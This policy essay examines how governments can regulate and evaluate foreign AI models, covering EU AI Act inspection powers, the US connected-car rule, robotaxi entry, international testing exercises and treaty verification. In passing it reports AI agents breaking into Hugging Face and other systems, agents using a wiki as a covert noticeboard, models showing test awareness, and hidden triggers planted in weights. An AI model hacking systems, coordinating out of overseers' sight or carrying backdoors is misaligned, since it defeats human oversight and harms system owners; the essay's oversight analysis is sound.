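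This kind of monitoring covers law-abiding users much better than criminals. If a cloud company blocks hacking requests, an attacker may instead run the model on rented bare processors or a purchased computer, where nobody logs what it does. The regulator would then have to learn about the misuse from the victims, who may not know that an AI model was involved.

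## Conditions on market entry and bans by origin

A regulator has the most influence over a foreign developer before the product goes on sale, when it can refuse market entry until the developer appoints a local representative, hands over documents or gives examiners access.

The developer will probably comply if it expects to lose more by refusing. Suppose the market is worth *V* to the developer, disclosure would cost it *C*, and it thinks the regulator would carry out its threat with probability *p*. Compliance then pays when

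p × V > C

If sales in a country are worth €200 million and the developer expects disclosure to cost it €30 million in leaked secrets, it should comply once it puts the chance of exclusion for refusing above 15 per cent. Sales in a small country are worth less, so the country gains from acting with others. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from downloaded copies, in which case the threat of exclusion gives it little reason to comply.

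Italy and South Korea put pressure on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 over personal data, not safety. Italy's data protection authority asked what data the company's chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, the company appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app, then restored them about two months later after revising its privacy policy. Neither country's action affected the model's weights, which anyone could still download.

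### What the EU can demand from a foreign AI developer

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

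The documentation describes the model's design, how the developer trained and tested it, where the training data came from and how much computing power the training took. But the developer writes the documentation itself and only has to give it to the AI Office on request.

Open models are exempt from several duties. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemptions end if the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

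| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

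The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Efficient models can stay below the threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each parameter in use, its training would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

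The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. For an open model, the Commission may need its own test results to justify the designation, because the developer does not have to give it technical documentation until the model is designated.

If the documents do not settle whether a developer is complying, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, its online text of this part of the Act, lets the Commission request access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what that can involve:

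- Access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model.
- Every level of access that the developer's own employees have.
- Permission to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.
- An order to switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do.

These powers would overcome several obstacles that outside examiners face. Examiners could, for example, suppress a closed model's internal signs of test awareness and keep their questions from the developer. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months.

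A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order it to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, so exclusion from the EU market is the stronger threat. Some developers may prefer to stay out of that market anyway. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. The Commission can then take action against that company, but the company may know nothing about how the model was trained.

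### How far the EU has used these powers

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply regardless of where the developer is headquartered, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 left Article 92 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponed rules include a hospital's duties to keep logs and report serious incidents, so the AI Office cannot yet rely on those reports.

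The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with it. The Commission has not named the recipients. Some were almost certainly outside the EU, because few European companies make general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, whose firm sells representation services, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected recipients to have appointed a representative, which only developers outside the EU must do.

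OpenAI has also filed an incident report, after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a noticeboard. The law requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when this one arrived. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall" AI models. By early December there was no public sign that it had used these powers to order a developer to give access, restrict a model or impose a fine.

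Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each company that received a request, and fully examining one model could occupy several of them for weeks.

### The American rule on connected cars

The United States has gone further with cars and bars some products because of who made them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on "connected vehicles", which exchange data with outside networks. The administration that took office that month kept the rule. It covers nearly all new passenger cars, but not vehicles above 10,000 pounds, such as heavy lorries and most buses.

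The rule bars two kinds of product if a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied them:

- Software for automated driving or for the car's outside communications, from model year 2027.
- Hardware for outside communications, such as cellular modems, from model year 2030.

The rule does not cover laser sensors or software that only runs a single component. It also exempts software written before 17 March 2026, unless a company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. Open-source software is exempt only if all its source code is available, so a driving model with published weights but secret training code would probably not qualify.

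A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control faces a broader ban. It may not sell connected cars of model year 2027 or later in the United States, even if Americans wrote all the software. It also may not run a commercial service there with self-driving versions of such cars. A robotaxi service like Baidu's would therefore need special permission, regardless of its safety record.

Other carmakers must send BIS a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year. In the declaration, the carmaker certifies that no barred company supplied the software and that it has checked its supply chain (eCFR, *ICTS Supply Chain*, 2025). It must be able to show who wrote each proprietary addition, and when. If nothing important has changed a year later, the carmaker can send a short confirmation instead. Knowingly false statements can lead to penalties.

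BIS can also permit a transaction that the rule would otherwise forbid. A general authorisation covers a category of cases, and BIS has issued three, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*. A specific authorisation covers one applicant, which must explain how it would limit the Chinese or Russian government's access to the product. BIS normally decides within 90 days and does not publish the decision.

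The first known decisions are hard to explain from the outside. Volvo Cars, which China's Geely controls, said in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation. Its sister company Polestar said on 25 June that BIS had refused it one (Mannes and Shepardson, *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*). Polestar argues that Volvo is allowed to sell an electric car with identical software, and had received no explanation for the difference, according to InsideEVs' *Polestar Still Has No Idea Why The U.S. Kicked It Out*. BIS may have had good reasons, such as better safeguards at Volvo, but it keeps them secret, so other carmakers cannot learn what they would have to change.

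The rule also affects American companies. Ford has applied for an authorisation because it builds its Lincoln Nautilus in China and installs American-written software there (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, would add ownership thresholds that could apply to carmakers based outside China. In July, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, said it needed substantial revision before it could become law (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

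### Why a test cannot rule out a bad update

In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security bases its restrictions on what a company could do to a car later. It does not claim that Chinese cars crash more often. Driving software is opaque even to the carmaker that buys it, and its supplier can change it remotely. An update could, for example, "erroneously and dangerously open a vehicle’s door while in motion". Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services, sometimes in secret, and requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before repairing them.

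Passing a test today is little evidence that a later update won't be hostile. If testing gives a regulator 99 per cent confidence in the current software, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a harmful update during the car's life, overall confidence is about 97 per cent (0.99 × 0.98), and even perfect testing could raise it only to 98 per cent.

The rule therefore controls who may write updates instead of examining each one. A carmaker does not have to file a new declaration just because it updates its software. This is consistent with BIS's reasoning, but the rule does not protect against an ordinary bad update from an approved supplier. Hackers could also break into an American supplier and send a malicious update from there.

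A less drastic option would be to have cars accept only updates that a domestic examiner had approved and signed. This would stop a foreign company from changing the software suddenly, but it would also delay urgent repairs. It would not stop a trigger that the developer had hidden well enough to pass the examination. Staff who assist the cars remotely would need separate controls, since they can affect a car without an update.

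One commenter on the draft rule called the threat hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid starting a conflict. BIS agreed that many of the risks lay in the future but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh its drawbacks. Crash records can't settle this disagreement, because a company that intended to misuse its cars only in a crisis would still have reason to run them safely until then.

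### Chinese robotaxis in other markets

The United States keeps Chinese robotaxi companies out, but they have entered other markets in stages. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide began carrying passengers through Uber's app in December 2024 with safety operators on board. It started a commercial service without the operators in November 2025, after the national authorities issued a permit. Dubai's transport authority agreed with Baidu in March 2025 to begin with 100 cars and expand to at least 1,000 by 2028.

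European countries have moved more slowly. Luxembourg gave Pony.ai a permit for road tests in April 2025. In Switzerland, Baidu and the public bus operator PostBus planned to map the area with safety drivers, then carry invited passengers, and finally remove the drivers. Under Swiss law, federal authorities must approve the vehicle, the canton must approve the area where it drives, and a person must monitor driverless cars remotely. A company with a national test permit still needs the same type approval and audit as any other manufacturer before it can sell its cars across the EU.

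Judging by their public conditions, these authorities mainly ask for a responsible local operator and evidence from local driving. That evidence accumulates fairly quickly for injuries. To show that its injury crash rate is no worse than that of American drivers, a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would cover that distance in about five months. Showing the same for deaths would take this fleet about 30 years.

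Staged entry also limits the damage from a hostile update, because an attacker who controlled 100 robotaxis could do much less than one who controlled a million private cars. A city can accept that risk for a trial and reconsider it before each expansion. The authority should decide in advance what would stop expansion, since a city that already depends on 1,000 robotaxis will find it harder to ban them.

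### Whether to ban Chinese AI models

Governments have at least three motives for restricting foreign technology, and each calls for different evidence.

| Motive | What the government fears | Evidence that bears on it | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A foreign state uses the product to spy or cause damage | Who controls updates, data and remote access | Local control, limits on sensitive uses, or a ban |
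| Safety | The product harms people in ordinary use | Tests, audits and incident records | The same approval rules for every developer |
| Trade | Domestic companies lose sales or technology | Prices, subsidies and signs of copying | Tariffs, sanctions or lawsuits |

Officials often combine these motives. BIS's explanation of the car rule discusses Chinese subsidies and industrial policy at length, but presents them as reasons that more Chinese technology may reach American roads. One way to identify the main motive is to ask what would persuade the government to lift the restriction. If neither a good safety record nor full domestic control of the software would be enough, the main motive is probably to protect an industry.

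Much of the American case against Chinese AI models concerns trade and technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that American developers accuse DeepSeek of copying capabilities by training on their models' answers, and that officials believe it used smuggled American chips. In it, Jessica Brandt suggests financial sanctions and adding the companies responsible to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Z.ai has kept releasing models since it was added to the list in January 2025. Such measures may punish copying, but they don't make the models safer for users.

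Chatham House is right that a model's origin is a poor guide to how safely it will behave. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. Tests have found weaker safeguards in several Chinese models, but a government concerned about weak safeguards can require all developers to meet a minimum standard.

The security argument is stronger, though it depends on how people use the model. If a British company sends its customers' data to a chatbot service in China, the developer can read the data, change the model without notice and receive orders from its government. The developer can do none of these things if the company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. BIS's main argument about cars therefore applies to the online service but hardly at all to the downloaded copy. The weights could still contain a hidden trigger, which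 nobody can rule out by testing.

A ban on the weights would also be costly and hard to define. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on one overall benchmark index at a quarter of the price, according to Luong. Chatham House expects a British ban to hurt companies that cannot afford the leading American models the most. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A government would have to decide whether a version that an American company retrained still counts as Chinese, and whether to ban the models that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama.

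Restricting particular uses would be easier to defend than banning models by origin. A government could bar untrusted developers' models from power grids, military systems and software that can act without human approval, where a hidden trigger could do the most damage. A start-up could still use the same weights to summarise documents. For sensitive uses, officials should also ask for evidence about domestic models, because a disloyal employee or a hacker can plant a trigger in those too.

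## Proposals for international evaluation and certification of AI

A regulator in Chile that wants evidence about a Chinese or American model has few places to get it, because only a handful of governments can test a frontier model well. Sharing the testing would save money and could give small countries better evidence than their own staff could produce. But governments that compete over AI would have to trust each other's examiners or accept examiners who are independent of all of them. So far, a group of mostly friendly governments has agreed on how to run some tests, but no government has promised to accept another's results.

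### The network of government testers

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator (the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The ten members listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

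The members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to find out why their results differ. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the American one, although both gave it the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to how each program picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the model would have failed in Singapore before the correction and passed in the United States because of differences in the testing software.

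Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent, and this time no mistake explained the difference. The American team had put more effort into its prompt and got the highest score, so regulators who want comparable results also have to agree on how much effort teams should spend on prompting.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. Members put translated questions about crime, privacy and other risks to two open-weight models, and another AI model graded the replies. The grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts checked them and found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) warned against treating the results as a sign that either model was unsafe or fit for release.

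The third exercise tested agents on about 1,500 tasks in which they might leak sensitive information or assist fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, and the best result in any language was about 57 per cent. The best results in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were about 99 per cent, but that exercise used different models and topics.

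The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If an agent truly passed 40 per cent of its tasks, and every disagreement were an unsafe run that the judge marked as safe, the more accurate judge would report a pass rate of 63 per cent. In a separate set of hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures.

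### What the members have agreed

In July 2026 the members completed their first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It advises examiners to decide what to measure before they start, keep full logs, and record the model version, the provider and every setting. It also recommends that they check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. If a model mentions that it may be under test, they should report this alongside the score.

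Under the guidance, examiners should also divide a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, 70 to 80 per cent for improving their prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. Otherwise, an examiner who tries many prompts will tend to pick one that happens to suit the scored questions, and the score will be too high.

These rules are sound, but they cover only existing tests that a computer can grade. The guidance leaves out tests of agents, attempts to get round safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every rule, get the same score and still disagree about whether a hospital may use the model. UK AISI says the members will work on further practices next,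 particularly for agents.

The network doesn't certify models, and membership gives an institute no right to inspect a developer. Its members can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. But no Chinese authority has agreed to the methods, so none has much reason to accept an unfavourable result. National interests also remain within the network. NIST (2026) said in February that its testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions.

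### Certifying governments instead of companies

A more ambitious plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international body that would judge how well each country supervises its AI developers, and leave the supervision of individual companies to national regulators. The plan has these steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
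2. Each state puts the standards into national law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and how its regulator applies them. If they meet the standards, it certifies the whole jurisdiction.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
5. Members can also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions.
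6. The organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that each new member adds to the pressure on the countries outside.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, argues that an international body is needed because separate national and regional rules will not be enough without coordination. A country with strict rules can still import products from a country with none. The plan would also mean that the international body does not have to test every model and that most company secrets stay with national regulators.

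The pressure depends on how large the membership is. Suppose a country exports €40 billion of affected goods a year, and proper oversight would cost it €10 billion. A complete ban by the members would cost the country more than oversight only if they bought more than a quarter of those exports. A small founding group would therefore have little influence over the United States or China, whose companies can also sell to large markets at home.

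The import ban would be hard to apply. If a German engineer uses a Chinese model to write part of a car's software, the car's supply chain contains Chinese AI, but customs officers can't tell by looking at the car. Members could limit the ban to products that run a model when used and require the importer to declare where the model came from, much as the American rule on connected cars does for software. A downloaded open-weight model would still escape the ban.

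### How auditors examine an aviation authority

Trager and colleagues borrow partly from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits its member states. The auditors use a list of several hundred questions about a country's laws, its aviation authority, and how that authority licenses pilots, airlines and aircraft. They interview officials, read inspection records and visit some airlines and airports to see whether the inspections really happen. The main score is

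effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions

A country with satisfactory answers to 480 of 600 questions scores 80 per cent. The score could hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO separately announces a "significant safety concern" if a country does not promptly correct one.

ICAO's members can act on what its audits find, though ICAO itself can't ground an airline. Its auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious problems in how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and ICAO announced a significant safety concern in June. In December, after its own assessment, the American FAA gave Thailand its lower safety rating, which stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. Thailand created a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the safety concern in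 October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until April 2025.

The Thai case supports the proposal's main idea, because a foreign audit and the threat of lost business led a government to rebuild its regulator. A similar approach might work for a mid-sized country with a few AI companies. Auditors could check whether the regulator has the legal power to stop a release, how many qualified examiners it employs, and whether it has ever used its powers against a large domestic company. They could learn most of this without seeing a model's parameters.

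The comparison with civil aviation is weaker for the countries that build frontier models. Local officials can stop a foreign airliner at the airport, but a model can arrive over the internet. ICAO also audits countries against detailed standards that its members have developed since the 1940s, and AI has nothing comparable. ICAO has nearly 200 member countries, so it can find auditors with no stake in the result, but most people who know how to examine a frontier model work in the United States, China or Britain.

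A good audit result doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, and its aviation authority still approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Several proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A country declares its material, and for each plant the inspectors calculate

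missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A nuclear plant's material balance is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting such a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the balance's standard error must be below about 2.4 kilograms (8 divided by 3.3). A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If the standard error is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kilograms, a yearly calculation would reliably detect only losses above about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore calculate the balance more often and add cameras and seals.

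AI has no material that inspectors can account for the way they account for plutonium. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Governments can count advanced chips, but the number needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find better training methods, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

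A count also covers only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. AI inspectors would need a similar right to look for undeclared data centres, whose heat and heavy electricity use could help inspectors find them.

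The nuclear system also treats the strongest powers leniently. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would exempt the United States and China, whose models are the main reason for wanting a treaty.

### How far countries trust each other's software certificates

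The Common Criteria arrangement is closer to product certification. About 30 countries, not including China, use a shared method to assess the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines the product, a national body issues the certificate, and the other members recognise it. Members also review each other's certification bodies.

The method has seven assurance levels, which measure how thorough the laboratory's evaluation was. At level 2, the laboratory examines the basic design and the developer's tests, and runs some tests of its own. From level 4, it must also examine at least part of the source code. At level 7, the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design.

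Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product meets detailed requirements that the members wrote together for that type of product. A member can also refuse a certificate when its own laws require it to, for instance for a system that will hold classified information. Laboratories do not examine source code at level 2, so even allied governments generally do not trust each other's judgement on evaluations that do.

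The level also does not show whether the requirements were demanding enough. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, based on requirements that assumed users were not hostile. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread around the world through a serious flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP.

This suggests that countries should start by recognising AI test results that another laboratory can easily repeat, as they did with headlamps. If an institute in Singapore publishes its questions, settings and logs, a French regulator can accept the score after repeating a small sample. Members could also write common requirements for a type of product, such as how well an AI assistant that reads email must resist planted instructions, and recognise certificates only for products that meet them.

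### The initiatives of 2026

China has set up a rival forum. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO will promote the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. By November it had 38 founding members. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters on 9 November that China was the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

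WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for it: building members' AI skills, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. These do not include evaluating or certifying models. But *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a regional communications body with members in the former Soviet Union, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. Harmonisation could eventually lead to common tests, and perhaps to a set of standards that competes with the network's.

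A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog proposed a stronger WAICO, modelled on the IAEA, that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The organisation its members created is much closer to a development agency. Chatham House describes WAICO's purpose as counterbalancing American influence over global AI norms. But Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the testing network, so it could at least pass test methods between them.

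The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

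| Initiative | Who has joined | What they have promised | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | To cooperate on AI development and governance | No certification among its priorities |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits; the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
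| UN call | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Governments would have to negotiate and accept a framework |

The most useful part of the Paris Call for a foreign regulator is its promise of shared alerts, because a company usually learns of an incident long before anyone else. The words "where appropriate" let each signatory decide when outside testing is necessary. Guterres cannot compel governments to act, and his successor will have to pursue the framework after his term ends on 31 December 2026.

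### Checking an agreement between rivals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States and China could verify compliance with a treaty if each expected the other to cheat. It describes six largely independent layers of checks for data centres with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

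Several imperfect layers can together catch violations that individual layers would miss. If each of the six had an even chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, a violation would escape all of them only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). If a cheating government could defeat three layers with one trick, such as compromising the chips before installing them, the chance of escaping detection would be at least 12.5 per cent. Baker and colleagues also point out that most of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attempt to break it.

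Some treaty rules are easier to verify than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations and tracking advanced chips. By the estimate given earlier, Kimi K2's training used about three times that limit. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because developers could otherwise build ever stronger models below the limit. This restriction would be much harder to verify than the limit itself, because inspectors can look for a large data centre, but a few researchers can work on a better training method with a small number of computers.

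### Objections and replies

Governments worry, with reason, that foreign examiners would steal secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. One safeguard is to limit what examiners can learn. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met the agreed criteria, so that inspectors would not learn how a warhead was built. A sealed test of an AI model could similarly release only a score, if neither side had tampered with the equipment. Jurisdictional certification also reduces the risk because foreign auditors would mostly examine the regulator, though they would probably still want to read some of its files on companies, just as ICAO's auditors visit airlines.

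Tests can also spread dangerous knowledge. An attacker can learn from a good set of questions about biological weapons which steps are difficult, and anyone can use a published jailbreak to bypass a model's safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that examiners should publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. UK AISI describes its approach as being open about aims and methods while withholding sensitive datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding these conflicts with another principle in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that outsiders should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation. Allied institutes can address this conflict by letting vetted staff from one repeat the other's secret tests. The United States and China are unlikely to exchange questions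 about weapons, but each could test a model with its own questions and compare only the conclusions.

A government might also approve its own companies' products too easily, especially when it regards them as a source of national power. Shipping has long had this problem, because owners can register their ships in countries with weak supervision. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. European and other maritime authorities that cooperate under a 1982 agreement publish rankings of countries based on how often inspectors detain their ships. Receiving authorities could do the same with AI by testing a sample of the models that each country has approved and publishing the failure rate. But there are few frontier models, so the samples would be small. If 20 approved models all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

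International standards are also slow to develop. ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. The testing network's first guidance left out agents, although agents were already breaking into computer systems. To reduce the delay, governments could put only lasting duties in a treaty, such as testing before release, reporting incidents and giving a regulator the power to stop a product. They could let a technical committee update the tests. Auditors could then check how recently a national authority had replaced the tests that every new model passes.
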